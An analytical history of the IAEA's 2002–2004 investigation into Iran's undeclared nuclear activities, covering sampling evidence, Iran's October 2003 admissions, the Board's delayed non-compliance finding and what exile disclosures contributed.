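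A uranium particle's enrichment level doesn't show which country's centrifuges produced it, when they did so, or how much material they made. Particles can also arrive from elsewhere on a second-hand machine, a crate or a sleeve. Finding no such particles proves little as well, because someone may have scrubbed the walls or removed the contaminated equipment.

### Whose uranium it was

Inspectors took samples at the Natanz pilot plant between March and June 2003 to record its condition before any uranium arrived. On 11 June the Agency told Iran's mission in Vienna that some of the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium. These samples came from the plant's chemical traps, which catch UF6 in the gas pumped out of the centrifuges. Iran had declared no highly enriched uranium and said that no nuclear material had yet entered the plant.

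On 16 September, the IAEA told Iran that the samples from Kalaye Electric contained particles of both high-enriched and low-enriched uranium that did not match any material in Iran's declared stock. The renovation had not removed all the traces, but it had prevented inspectors from sampling the equipment where it stood.

Iran had already said at a meeting in August that the particles at Natanz came into the country on imported centrifuge parts, and it later said the same about those at Kalaye Electric. This explanation was reasonable, but it contradicted half of Iran's February account, the claim that the programme was indigenous. Iran gave up that claim at the same August meeting. The particles helped to disprove it even if Iran was telling the truth about where they came from.

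The IAEA could test such an explanation by comparing samples, and had just done so in another case. It had found traces of depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, in shielded cells at two nuclear installations in Tehran. Iran suggested that the traces had come in on shielded containers from abroad. The IAEA compared them with samples taken in the countries Iran named and concluded that this was possible.

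The comparison was harder for the centrifuge parts. In February 2004 the IAEA set out three problems with Iran's claim that imported parts had caused all the contamination. Parts made in Iran carried mostly low enriched uranium, while the imported ones carried both low and highly enriched uranium. The mix of particles at Kalaye Electric differed from the mix at Natanz. Uranium enriched to 36% came almost entirely from one room at Kalaye Electric, with only negligible traces on the imported parts. Certain research reactors outside Iran use fuel of that enrichment, and the room was contaminated enough to suggest that someone had kept more than a trace of the material there.

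By November 2004 the IAEA had taken about 300 samples and become more inclined to believe Iran. Inspectors had found many particles of about 54% enrichment on the imported parts and on rotors Iran had assembled from them. Many particles also contained unusually high levels of uranium-236, an isotope that forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron in a reactor without splitting. This suggested that whoever enriched the uranium had started with material recovered from used reactor fuel. Some results from a possible country of origin also showed raised uranium-236, though at a different level. Inspectors also thought that quality control equipment that had handled the imported parts might have contaminated Iran's own parts.

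The samples from Kalaye Electric contained practically no depleted uranium, a byproduct of enrichment, but this does not rule out enrichment there. Iran admitted enriching uranium to 1.2% at the site, which must have produced some depleted uranium. The tests were very small, and the renovation may have removed any traces they left.

The Agency concluded that the data "tends, on balance, to support" Iran's account of where much of the contamination came from. But information from the state that had supplied most of the parts indicated that some of the highly enriched particles came from elsewhere. The Agency was still considering whether they came from undeclared enrichment, undeclared uranium imports, or contaminated equipment from other suppliers. It was also negotiating to take its own samples in the supplier state, which would allow a much better comparison than the results the state had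 chosen to share.

The particles in the first results in 2003 showed that Iran's declarations had left something out, but they fell well short of proving that Iran had made weapons material. The Arms Control Association said at the time only that the particles could be evidence of this.

### Depleted uranium in the waste

The inspectors found the clearest chemical contradiction while checking Iran's claim that it had turned most of the 1991 UF4 into uranium metal at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, where the Agency took samples. Between February and July, Iran also said repeatedly that it had never made UF4 or UF6 from nuclear material, even on a laboratory scale, because the foreign drawings for the Esfahan plant had been good enough.

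In July the results showed depleted UF4 mixed with natural UF4. Iran had declared no depleted UF4, and all the UF4 imported in 1991 was natural. Contamination, the usual defence, was a much weaker explanation here than at Natanz. A container shielded with depleted uranium might shed a few particles of metal or oxide, but UF4 is a specific compound that has to be manufactured.

On 19 August Iran acknowledged that its scientists had made UF4 in a Tehran laboratory from depleted UO2 that Iran had imported in 1977. In 1998 Iran had told the Agency that 13.1 of the 50 kilograms in that shipment had been lost in processing, but some of that material had gone into the UF4 experiments.

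On 9 October Iran went much further, acknowledging that between 1981 and 1993 it had made practically all the important materials in uranium conversion, including UF6, in kilogram quantities without reporting any of it. The IAEA worked out where the uranium had come from. Iran had declared 45 of 85 kilograms of processed natural uranium concentrate as losses, and chemists had turned some of that into about 12 kilograms of UO2 for further experiments. They had also made 6.5 kilograms of UF6 from 9.4 kilograms of the 1991 UF4, which Iran had declared as a loss earlier in 2003.

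Some loss is normal in a chemical laboratory, since uranium sticks to equipment and ends up in waste. Iran could therefore hide experiments by recording the uranium they used as losses. With hindsight, losses of a quarter in one case and more than half in another deserved more suspicion than they seem to have received in 1998. The entries balanced on paper, so inspectors could not expose the deception from the books alone. They exposed it through a sample containing a compound that, according to Iran, nobody there had made.

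### Leads and proof

The exiles played no visible part in this last discovery. It began with the supplier state's confirmation, which led inspectors to the undeclared laboratory, the cylinders and the waste. The exiles' information had led them to Natanz and Kalaye Electric. The missing 1.9 kilograms of UF6 connected the two lines of inquiry, because it had come from two small cylinders that the exiles had not mentioned and had been fed into centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric workshop.

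None of the inspectors' tests directly showed Iran feeding uranium into a centrifuge. The weighing showed a loss, experts inferred that centrifuge tests must have happened, and the particles at Kalaye Electric were mostly too highly enriched to have come from the tests Iran eventually described. Each finding had a possible innocent explanation, and Iran offered several, but these became harder to reconcile. Iran admitted the tests on 21 October, ten days before the Board's deadline for full cooperation. The exiles had alleged centrifuge testing at the workshop eight months earlier. Iran could dismiss their claim as enemy propaganda, but it could not dismiss the weighing or the laboratory results that way.

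| Iran's statement | Test | Date of test | Revised statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uranium import in 1991 appeared in Iran's reports | Confirmation by the supplier state | Shortly before Iran's admission in February 2003 | February 2003: Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds but did not have to report them |
| Nobody had used the imported UF6 | Weighing of the cylinders | March 2003 | March 2003: 1.9 kg had leaked. October 2003: Iran had used it to test centrifuges |
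| The programme began in 1997 and relied on open sources | Experts' examination of the design and talks with Iranian officials | June 2003 | August 2003: it began in 1985, with foreign drawings from about 1987 and imported parts |
| No nuclear material had entered the Natanz pilot plant, and Iran had no highly enriched uranium | Particle analysis | Samples from March to June 2003; first results on 11 June | August 2003: imported parts had brought the particles in |
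| Iran had never made UF4 or UF6 from nuclear material | Analysis of samples from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories | July 2003 | August 2003: it had made UF4 in a laboratory. October 2003: it had made nearly all the conversion materials, including UF6 |
| Kalaye Electric had made parts but never used nuclear material | Particle analysis, alongside the experts' findings and the missing UF6 | Samples in August 2003; results on 16 September | October 2003: Iran had tested centrifuges there with UF6 between 1999 and 2002 |

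## The admission of 18 years of undeclared work and its consequences

In its letter of 21 October 2003, Iran admitted more than the inspectors had proved. It admitted testing centrifuges, which the missing UF6 and the samples from Kalaye Electric had made hard to deny, but it also admitted separating plutonium. By September, inspectors knew that someone had irradiated undeclared uranium in the Tehran research reactor, the first step towards plutonium. The IAEA reports no evidence from before the letter of the second step, reprocessing.

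### Why Iran disclosed in October

On 12 September the Board had decided, in the words of the safeguards agreement, that it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to remedy its failures and cooperate fully by the end of October. It also asked ElBaradei to report by November so that the Board could draw "definitive conclusions".

The best account of how Iranian officials reacted is Rowhani's speech to the Supreme Cultural Revolution Council. Iran Watch dates the speech to 1 November 2004, which is almost certainly closer than the mid-2005 date in the Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*. Rowhani closed by telling his audience that it was time to break their fast. 1 November 2004 fell within Ramadan, while in 2005 Ramadan began only after the journal had printed the text. Rowhani was therefore still in charge of the negotiations when he spoke, and the events he described were about a year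 old.

Rowhani said that until mid-2003 the Atomic Energy Organization had handled both the diplomacy and the engineering, and had thought the case unimportant. The Foreign Ministry strongly disagreed. After the September resolution, officials concluded that even if Iran cooperated fully, it would end up before the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. A complete account of Iran's past work could send the case there, and an incomplete one would do so by violating the resolution. American troops had just occupied Iraq, and Rowhani thought Iran was not ready to face the Council.

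Concealment also looked less and less likely to work. China had told Iran that it had reported their joint projects to the IAEA, and Russia had reported equipment it had sold. The Agency had obtained a dissertation by a student of a professor who had run a secret test in Tehran. A scholar who had worked on another project had described it in an international journal. One IAEA official advised the Iranians to be sure to include a test from 10 or 12 years earlier. Rowhani concluded that the Agency was "fully informed about most of the cases we thought were unknown".

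That probably overstates what the Agency knew. Some of Rowhani's listeners thought Iran should have kept everything secret, and he could defend the disclosure more easily if it had revealed little. He also gave few dates, so it is unclear how many of these leaks officials knew about when they made the decision. But the examples are specific, and none involves the exiles.

France, Germany and Britain offered Iran some protection. They had written to Tehran that summer, asking it, among other things, to give up making its own nuclear fuel, and Iran invited their foreign ministers to visit. On 16 October, before the ministers arrived, Rowhani told ElBaradei that Iran had decided to disclose all its past and present nuclear activities within a week and was ready to accept the Additional Protocol.

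The ministers negotiated with Rowhani on 21 October from morning until about three in the afternoon. Iran agreed to cooperate fully with the IAEA, sign the protocol and suspend enrichment and reprocessing. In return, according to Rowhani, the ministers promised to resist American pressure to send the case to the Security Council. Aghazadeh's letter to ElBaradei is also dated 21 October and arrived two days later.

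Rowhani maintained that Iran would have taken all these steps without a deal. His announcement to ElBaradei five days earlier supports this claim, though Iran may already have expected the Europeans to agree.

### What the 18 years measured

In its November report, the IAEA wrote that Iran had acknowledged developing a centrifuge programme for 18 years and a laser enrichment programme for 12. The 18 years run from 1985, when Iran decided to start the centrifuge programme, to 2003. Iran had already admitted the 1985 decision in August.

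By Iran's account, technicians did not put uranium into the centrifuges until 1999. From 1985 to 1997, the centrifuge work took place mainly at the Atomic Energy Organization's premises in Tehran. Iran obtained about 2,000 components from abroad, but many of the machines crashed, and Iran blamed poor parts. The work then moved to Kalaye Electric, where Iran learned to make all the components itself, and moved again to Natanz in 2002.

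For about 14 of the 18 years, no Iranian centrifuge held nuclear material, so the safeguards agreement did not require Iran to report the research. Iran had to declare the Kalaye Electric workshop only because of the tests that began there in 1999.

This chronology depends heavily on Iran's own account. The man who ran the centrifuge research from 1992 to 2001 could show inspectors his personal notebooks, but Iran had no detailed technical reports or nuclear material accounts.

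People soon confused the age of the programme with the length of the violation. Iran had produced plutonium and enriched uranium for much less than 18 years, but a BBC interviewer told Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, that it had been producing both while denying it for 18 years. The interview appears in *IAEA Report on Iran, excerpts and reaction, November 12-13*, a compilation by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

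| Activity | Span of the programme | Years when Iran used the uranium | Uranium used | Most advanced result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge enrichment | 1985–2003 | 1999–2002 | 1.9 kg of UF6 | Uranium enriched to 1.2% |
| Laser enrichment | 1991–2003 | 1999–2000 and 2002–2003 | 30 kg of uranium metal | Tiny amounts enriched to slightly over 3% |
| Conversion experiments | 1981–1993 | 1981–1993 | Tens of kilograms of uranium compounds | 6.5 kg of UF6 and over 10 kg of UF4 |
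| Plutonium separation | 1988–1992 | 1988–1992 | 7 kg of depleted UO2, of which 3 kg was processed | About 200 micrograms of plutonium, by Iran's estimate |

Iran's unreported conversion experiments with nuclear material began in 1981, four years before the centrifuge decision and earlier than the headlines suggested. Iran ended its own research on UF4 and UF6 in 1993 because, it said, a foreign supplier had become involved in designing the Esfahan plant. Chemists also turned about 377 kg of the UF4 imported in 1991 into uranium metal. Iran told the IAEA of this in March 2003 and said the metal was for radiation shielding. In October it admitted that it had also wanted the metal for the laser programme.

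### Lasers

Laser enrichment works because uranium-235 and uranium-238 atoms absorb very slightly different colours of light. In the method Iran mostly pursued, operators vaporise uranium metal and tune a laser to strip electrons only from the uranium-235, which they can then collect with an electric field.

The Agency's 12-year count for the laser programme starts with a 1991 contract, under which a foreign supplier provided 50 kg of natural uranium metal and a laboratory for enriching milligrams of uranium. Iran had signed its first laser contract in 1975, under the shah. Counted from then, the laser programme would have been a decade older than the centrifuge programme. Iran had reported importing the uranium for the 1975 project but had told the Agency about neither the laboratory nor the work in it.

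Iran still misdated its laser programme in the October letter, writing that it had run from 1991 to 2000. Within about ten days Iranian officials acknowledged the later experiments at Lashkar Ab'ad, which had used 22 of the 30 kg of metal. Iran had wanted more powerful lasers for that site, but the supplier could not get export licences for them.

### Plutonium

To make the plutonium, scientists irradiated capsules of depleted UO2 in the Tehran research reactor, typically for two weeks. They then dissolved some of the material and chemically separated the plutonium in three shielded glove boxes. The uranium came from the 1977 import. The IAEA had exempted it from safeguards in 1978 at Iran's request, and Iran later recorded the part it irradiated as a processing loss. Iranian officials said they did the work to learn about the fuel cycle and gain experience in reprocessing.

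On 8 November Iran showed inspectors the plutonium, which was in solution in two small bottles, one of which had leaked all its contents into its outer container. In February 2004 the IAEA reported that, by its calculations, the uranium should have yielded substantially more than the 200 micrograms Iran claimed. But even a thousand times that amount would have been only a fifth of a gram, and the IAEA assumes that a first weapon needs about 8 kg. The experiments mattered because they gave Iranian chemists practice in extracting plutonium from irradiated uranium, a step needed to make a bomb from a heavy water reactor's spent fuel.

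In summing up the admissions, the Agency said that most of the breaches involved limited quantities of material but concerned the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle. It added that the material needed more processing before anyone could use it in a weapon.

### What the letter left out

Iran said its October declaration covered "the full scope of Iranian nuclear activities". Three months later it acknowledged that it had received drawings of a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2, from foreign sources in 1994. Everything it had declared until then concerned an older design, the P-1.

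A private company in Tehran had worked on the P-2 centrifuge under a 1999 or 2000 contract with the Atomic Energy Organization. The original design called for long rotors of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, joined by flexible bellows. The company's owner told inspectors he thought Iran could not make these, so he had produced seven shorter rotors from carbon composite and tested them mechanically, without uranium. After June 2003 the equipment went to Pars Trash, the company where Iran had hidden the Kalaye Electric centrifuges.

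Iranian officials first said that they had left the P-2 centrifuge out of their October 2003 declaration because they were short of time, which the IAEA found "difficult to comprehend". In February 2004 Iran made a better argument, that its safeguards agreement didn't require it to report research without nuclear material. This was correct, and it also applied to the first 14 years of the P-1 programme. But Iran had described the P-1 work in detail in the declaration and called the result a "complete centrifuge R&D chronology", so it could hardly claim that the declaration was meant to cover only what the agreement required.

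The Agency came to suspect the omission after talking to former Iranian officials and carrying out "verification activities elsewhere". The quoted phrase probably refers to Libya, which gave up its own secret nuclear programme that winter and had obtained much the same technology from the same foreign sources. Iran could not control what its middleman's other customers might reveal, and Rowhani told his colleagues that Iran had not known Libya was one of them.

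The letter also did not explain an experiment with polonium-210, an intensely radioactive isotope that reactors make from bismuth. Inspectors noticed in the Tehran reactor's records that bismuth had been irradiated there between 1989 and 1993. Polonium-210 can power small nuclear batteries, and with beryllium it can supply the neutrons that start the chain reaction in some weapon designs. Iran said it had been studying batteries, and later said the work also concerned neutron sources for industry. Two of the scientists told inspectors that their attempt to extract polonium had failed. Iran had no duty to declare bismuth, but it had few records left to support its explanation.

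### The dispute over "no evidence"

The most contested sentence in the November report stated that "to date" there was "no evidence" that the undeclared material and activities "were related to a nuclear weapons programme". In the next sentence, the Agency warned that, because of Iran's past concealment, it would need some time before it could conclude that the programme was exclusively peaceful.

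The finding covered only the activities in the report and only what the Agency knew by then. Some press reports presented it as a finding that Iran had not sought a bomb. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Hamidreza Assefi, said the report had in several cases proved Iran's claims of peaceful intent. He described the plutonium work as very preliminary and done only for laboratory purposes.

Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, objected mainly to how Iran was using the report. The Acronym Institute records that she accepted that the IAEA had reported no evidence of a weapons programme but called it an "overstatement" to suggest that this should end concern. She stressed that Iran had been untruthful and that the Agency itself expected to need time.

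The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation with its own nuclear specialists, disputed the finding. Tom Cochran, the director of its nuclear programme, found it "dumbfounding" that the Agency could describe 18 years of secret work on enrichment and plutonium and then report no evidence of a weapons programme, saying, "If that's not evidence, I don't know what is" (NRDC, 2003).

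Much of this disagreement is about the word "evidence". Cochran used it in the everyday sense of anything that makes a conclusion more likely. A state that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and has a strong reason to hide its work on them, so in that sense the concealed experiments were clearly evidence. The IAEA seems to have meant a direct link between the work and a weapon, such as a design or an order from the military. It could have avoided the argument by writing that it had found no proof.

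Iran's alternative explanation was that it had hidden the programme from its suppliers' governments. Aghazadeh wrote in his October letter that Iran had been reluctant to disclose its activities for fear of wider sanctions. Rowhani gave a similar reason in private, and the undelivered lasers partly support him, since they show that foreign governments did block sales. But fear of sanctions better explains the secret purchases than Iran's failure to report small experiments with uranium it already had.

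Rowhani also told the Supreme Cultural Revolution Council that Iran had never wanted a bomb. This is slightly stronger evidence than a public denial, although he might not have told this audience about a weapons programme even if there had been one. In the same speech he said that the world had opposed both Pakistan's bomb and Brazil's fuel cycle, but had worked with each country once it succeeded. He seems to have meant that Iran should complete its fuel cycle and present the world with a fait accompli, but his choice of Pakistan as an example is hard to read as reassuring.

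The Agency eventually moved closer to Cochran's view. In December 2015 it concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device, though the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. That conclusion relied heavily on information received after 2003, so the earlier sentence may have accurately described what the Agency had in its files at the time.

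### Suspension and the protocol

On 10 November 2003, the date of the IAEA's report, Iran accepted the text of the Additional Protocol and announced that it was suspending enrichment. Two days later it shut down the centrifuges at the Natanz pilot plant, and inspectors sealed the equipment that fed uranium into them. Iran signed the protocol in December, and that month inspectors used the wider access it gave them to examine two mass spectrometers at Karaj. The instruments had measured samples for the laser programme, and Iran had left them out of its October declaration.

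The Board had asked Iran to stop all enrichment-related activities, but Iran's suspension was narrower, and it went on assembling centrifuges and making parts. By mid-January it had added about 120 machines to the 800 it had built before November. It agreed to stop assembling them only on 24 February 2004, the day the IAEA issued its next report.

In the extracts that The Iran Primer published, Rowhani told his colleagues that Iran had suspended work only "in those areas where we did not have technical problems". Meanwhile, engineers were finishing the conversion plant at Esfahan, which was to make the UF6 for Natanz. Rowhani credited their progress to the calm that the negotiations had created. Iran resumed making parts and assembling centrifuges after the Board kept the case on its agenda in June 2004. Rowhani had an interest in presenting his concessions as clever tactics, but inspectors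 had counted the extra centrifuges themselves.

### Why the non-compliance finding took until 2005

On 26 November 2003 the Board adopted a resolution that "strongly deplored" Iran's "failures and breaches of its obligation to comply" with the safeguards agreement. The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance, a finding that the IAEA's statute would have required it to report to the Security Council. It warned that if any further serious failures emerged, it would meet immediately to consider all its options.

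According to Rowhani, the United States wanted the case sent to the Council and had the support of Australia, South Korea and Japan, but the three European governments kept their promise. He recalled that the Russians were pleased to see Britain oppose the United States.

*The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012) contrasts Iran's case with those of Iraq in 1991, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993 and 1994, when the IAEA routinely reported violations to the Security Council as non-compliance. It says the Board took more than two years to find Iran in non-compliance. That is correct counting from the Agency's first list of failures in June 2003, but the delay was 22 months counting from the November report. Pierre Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards department during most of this period, so he is well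 informed but not detached.

They point to several causes. There was no agreed definition of non-compliance, so the Board had to make a political judgement about the secretariat's technical findings. The Board also preferred to decide by consensus, and the invasion of Iraq had divided its members. Iran had a seat on the Board in September 2003. The lack of a definition seems the weakest explanation, since it had not prevented the earlier reports and the Board had already used the words "breaches of its obligation to comply".

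In September 2005, the month after Iran restarted uranium conversion at Esfahan, the Board found it in non-compliance. The finding cited breaches already detailed in the November 2003 report, so the delay was not for lack of proof. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month.

Whether the delay was a mistake depends on what Iran would have done if the Board had acted in 2003. Its reaction in 2006 suggests that an early referral could have deprived inspectors of the protocol just as they were starting to use it. That would have made the October declaration, which was still incomplete, harder to check. But Iran used the time to finish Esfahan, and other states could see that admitting years of breaches need not lead to a prompt referral to the Security Council. The delay was probably worth it for the first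 few months, when inspectors were learning a great deal, but it is harder to defend after Iran resumed building centrifuges in mid-2004.

The Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing the country, and referred it to the Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). The 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, including Natanz.

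## What public disclosure added to what governments already knew

If ElBaradei and Hibbs's sources are right about the date, the IAEA had the coordinates of Natanz and Arak about seven weeks before Jafarzadeh named the sites in Washington. In that case, inspectors learned little from the press conference about where to look. How much the public disclosure mattered depends on what the IAEA and its member states would have done if the information had stayed secret.

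### If there had been no press conference

The inquiry might have gone ahead without the exiles' disclosure. The United States had begun to share its suspicions before the exiles spoke, and it continued afterwards. According to the headline of Hibbs's December 2002 article, which Arms Control Wonk reproduces, Washington briefed the "Suppliers Group" on the suspected enrichment plant in October, presumably meaning the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting governments coordinate controls on nuclear trade. But the briefing came two months after the exiles' press conference and may have been a response to it.

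The IAEA also received evidence from sources unconnected to the exiles. A supplier state confirmed the 1991 uranium shipment because the IAEA kept asking. Iran planned to start the Natanz pilot plant in June 2003 and would have had to declare it before then. Libya gave up its own programme in December 2003, which let the IAEA see the network that had supplied both countries. Iran could hardly have hidden its centrifuge purchases for long after that, so the exiles probably brought the inquiry forward by 16 months at most.

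Those months could still have mattered a great deal. If Iran had kept quiet until the old rule required it to declare Natanz, and had then done so on time, inspectors could still have taken samples before any uranium arrived and would presumably have found the same highly enriched particles. But Iran would have looked like it was keeping the rules, and inspectors would have had less reason to ask about Kalaye Electric, a supposed watch factory in Tehran. Iran could have emptied and renovated it before anyone asked to see it.

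### A claim that anyone could quote

Secret information is awkward for inspectors to use in a meeting. If they ask about a building that only a spy or a reconnaissance satellite could have found, they reveal to the inspected government that it has a leak, and perhaps where. The state that supplied the information may therefore forbid the question. Inspectors can ask about a press report without this risk.

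In 2004 the IAEA wrote that Iran had acknowledged the Natanz plants after enquiries "prompted by open source reports". This is good evidence that the exiles gave the Agency something it could cite, but it does little to show that they were the reason the Agency asked, because officials concealing an American briefing would have written the same thing.

The exiles had said publicly that the site was nuclear, which gave ElBaradei a direct question to put to Aghazadeh. The Agency could perhaps have cited commercial satellite photographs instead, since its staff were already studying some that summer. But Iran could have asked why the Agency had bought a picture of that site, and an excavation seen from above could be for almost anything.

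The order of events gives this argument some support. The Agency had the coordinates for about seven weeks and, as far as is known, did not ask Iran about the sites. ElBaradei raised both with Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, in September, the month after the press conference. But seven weeks is not long for a few people to check photographs, and the General Conference was an obvious occasion to speak with Aghazadeh privately, so ElBaradei may have been planning to ask anyway.

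Publicity also makes information harder for other governments to ignore. A state can set aside a confidential briefing, particularly if it sells reactors to the country concerned or distrusts the state giving the briefing. The evidence for this is mixed. The Arms Control Association reports that the satellite study that followed the exiles' announcement caused alarm in the press. Washington publicly confirmed the facilities in December 2002. In June 2003, according to the Association, the foreign ministers of the European Union called on Iran to accept an Additional Protocol.

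The exiles' announcement started that sequence but had little effect by itself. Kerr notes that the US government did not officially react to it in August, and Washington confirmed it only after the satellite study. By the time the European ministers spoke, Iran had declared both enrichment plants and the IAEA had listed five failures, so the inspectors' work contributed at least as much to the ministers' statement as the exiles' announcement did.

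The clearest benefit of publicity came at the Kalaye Electric workshop. Within days of the exiles' February 2003 announcement about it, Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there. None of the accounts of what Washington gave the IAEA mentions this workshop. Iran did not have to declare a parts factory, so the IAEA (2003) based its request for a visit on Iran's "stated policy of transparency". Such a request is harder to refuse for a government that has publicly promised openness, although Iran still refused for several months.

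The press conference probably affected the timing of the inquiry and the terms on which the Agency could conduct it more than whether it happened. The exiles may have added more to what inspectors knew with their later information about Kalaye Electric than with their announcement about Natanz.

### Kinds of outside source

An inspector needs a more precise description of where the information came from than "the exiles." The table below shows what to expect from five kinds of source.

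| Source | Access | Usual motive | Who bears the risk | Openness to questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower: an insider who reports wrongdoing by his or her own organisation or state | Direct, and continuing if the person stays in the job | Conscience or a grievance | The whistleblower, who may lose a job or go to prison | Good, if there is a safe way to talk |
| Defector: an insider who has left for another country | Direct, but out of date from the day of departure | Safety, conviction or a new life | The defector, and relatives left behind | Good, though the host government decides who may ask |
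| Spy: an insider who secretly works for another state | Direct and continuing | Money, conviction or pressure | The spy, who may face execution | Only through the service that runs the spy |
| Opposition group | Mostly second-hand, through sympathisers | Weakening the government | Mainly the informants inside the country | Spokesmen take questions, but informants seldom can |
| Conduit: a group that publishes what another party obtained | None of its own | Publicity, or a favour to an ally | The group's reputation, if the arrangement comes out | Poor, because it may not know how the information was obtained |

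One source can belong in more than one row, as when a spy escapes and becomes a defector. The NCRI may have been both an opposition group with informants in Iran, as it said, and a conduit for a friendly government, as Shahriar Ahy said.

A hostile motive is a reason to check a claim but not to dismiss it, because an enemy gains more from an embarrassing fact than from an invention that inspectors can expose. Whether anyone can question the source often matters more than the motive. An inspector could learn a lot by asking an informant how he knew that a machine was a centrifuge. When reporters asked Jafarzadeh about a new claim in July 2003, he declined to identify his sources or give substantive evidence, according to Reuters' *Press Conference in Washington by the National Council of Resistance of Iran* (2003). He would have declined whether he was protecting a source in Tehran or had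 none there.

### Lashkar Ab'ad

Two leads from 2003 show what inspectors could do with such claims. On 27 May the exiles named two sites near Hashtgerd, west of Tehran. The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Newly-Detected Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2003) describes the more important one, Lashkar Ab'ad, as an 80-hectare compound that local people called "the Presidential Orchard". The exiles said the Atomic Energy Organization ran it through a front company, Noor-Afza-Gostar, and had installed several centrifuges for testing in a 50-by-30-metre hall.

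The builder, Silo Development Jihad, had supposedly also worked at Natanz. It had brought even its labourers from Tehran and made them promise in writing to keep quiet. If that is true, the exiles could have found the site simply through someone who knew the contractor from Natanz and asked where its crews went next. A silo builder at Natanz would also fit Rowhani's recollection of a wheat silo planned there.

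The exiles correctly identified the site's location, owner and purpose, which was enriching uranium. They were wrong about the method, because the plant used lasers rather than centrifuges. In August the IAEA wrote that open sources had alleged both laser and centrifuge work at the two sites, but the exiles' published text does not mention lasers. An informant who had heard only that the site was for enrichment might well have assumed it used centrifuges.

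Iran disclosed its laser work slowly. In May it acknowledged a substantial laser programme but said that none of the work concerned enrichment. It refused inspectors access to the laboratory in July. When it let them in that August, they saw technicians making and testing copper vapour lasers, which can be used for enrichment. Officials told them that the laboratory had originally studied fusion and spectroscopy, the analysis of materials by the light they absorb or emit. A week later Iran wrote that its closest work to enrichment had been a student's thesis on sulphur hexafluoride, a gas that contains no uranium.

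Samples that inspectors took on 6 October, shortly before Iran admitted the enrichment work, eventually showed uranium enriched to about 1%. The margin of error included the 0.8% that Iran had declared. IAEA specialists also judged that the system Iran had ordered could have produced highly enriched uranium if the supplier had delivered all of it, but the equipment that arrived could have made only grams.

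Governments had known something about this programme too. *Focusing on Iran's Laser Enrichment Program* (Ferguson and Boureston, 2004) refers to earlier unclassified reports by the CIA and Germany's foreign intelligence service that Iran was working on laser enrichment. It also describes how American pressure stopped a Russian institute from selling Iran a laser in September 2000. The exiles added an address that inspectors could visit, which these warnings had not provided.

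### Kolahdouz

Six weeks later, on 8 July, Jafarzadeh announced that the defence ministry had a secret enrichment site at Kolahdouz, about 14 kilometres west of Tehran. He said it was hidden among warehouses near a river bank, inside a large military complex. According to Voice of America's *Iranian Opposition Claims Tehran is Developing Nuclear Weapons* (2003), he called it a pilot facility and said Iran would use what it learned there at Natanz.

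The Agency chose three places to visit by matching them to the published descriptions. Inspectors reached them on 5 October, 89 days after the announcement. They found no sign of enrichment, and their samples were clean. Iran had ample warning. Iran's representative to the Agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said in Arab News' *IAEA Begins Iran Probe After Deal on Site Visits* (2003) that the two sides had agreed on a list of sites before that round of inspections began.

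The clean samples are weaker evidence against the claim than they look, because Jafarzadeh had said that enrichment "will take place" at Kolahdouz, and swabs would have found nothing if no uranium had arrived yet. The inspectors also saw no centrifuges, which is stronger evidence, although Iran could have removed any beforehand or the Agency could have picked the wrong warehouses.

These excuses are less convincing given what happened at other sites. Equipment that Iran had removed from Kalaye Electric and Lashkar Ab'ad reappeared after the October disclosure, but the Agency reported no such equipment from Kolahdouz. In November 2004 it wrote that it had found no nuclear-related activities there. The exiles were probably wrong about the site, or at least about what Iran was doing there.

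But at the same press conference Jafarzadeh also correctly announced that a uranium facility was under construction at Ardakan, in central Iran. Iran declared it in May 2004 as a mill for turning ore into uranium concentrate, and inspectors confirmed its status that October. The exiles had presented both claims with equal confidence, so only a visit could show which was true.

### What publicity cost

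Publicly naming a secret site warns the government running it. In *Iran Running Clandestine Laser Enrichment*, Jafarzadeh complains that Iran quickly moved equipment out of Lashkar Ab'ad after he named the site in May 2003. Iran told the IAEA that it had dismantled the plant that same month. If both accounts are right and the announcement was the cause, Iran emptied the plant in the last five days of May. That is possible for a small laboratory, but Iran may have started earlier, because inspectors had been asking about its other enrichment work since February.

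The Agency recovered part of what it had lost when Iranian officials showed inspectors the laser equipment and the uranium metal in storage at Karaj on 28 October. The damage at Kalaye Electric lasted longer, and the Agency was still complaining about it a year later.

Telling the IAEA privately might not have helped much in 2003, because inspectors had no right to visit either site unannounced, and a request to visit would have warned Iran just as the exiles' press conference did. Privacy becomes much more valuable once inspectors can visit at short notice, as the Additional Protocol allows in some circumstances, because a public announcement then deprives them of surprise.

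Public disclosure also endangers the people who leaked the information. According to the exiles, staff at Lashkar Ab'ad could not give anyone the address of their workplace or discuss its function outside, even among themselves. The exiles published the wording of these rules, along with the size of the hall and the name of the builder. Each detail makes a claim easier to check, but it also narrows the list of people who could have leaked it. A private report can include the details without revealing them to the security service.

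The third drawback is that the group's later claims drew attention whether or not they were true. On the day of the Kolahdouz announcement, US Senator Sam Brownback repeated it as fact. His office's *Iran Update* quotes him as saying that opponents of the regime had announced two new locations "being used to develop nuclear weapons", and that Iran could have a bomb by the end of 2005. One of the two was the ore mill. An American official quoted by Reuters was more careful, calling the group's record "checkered" while granting that it had startled many people over Natanz.

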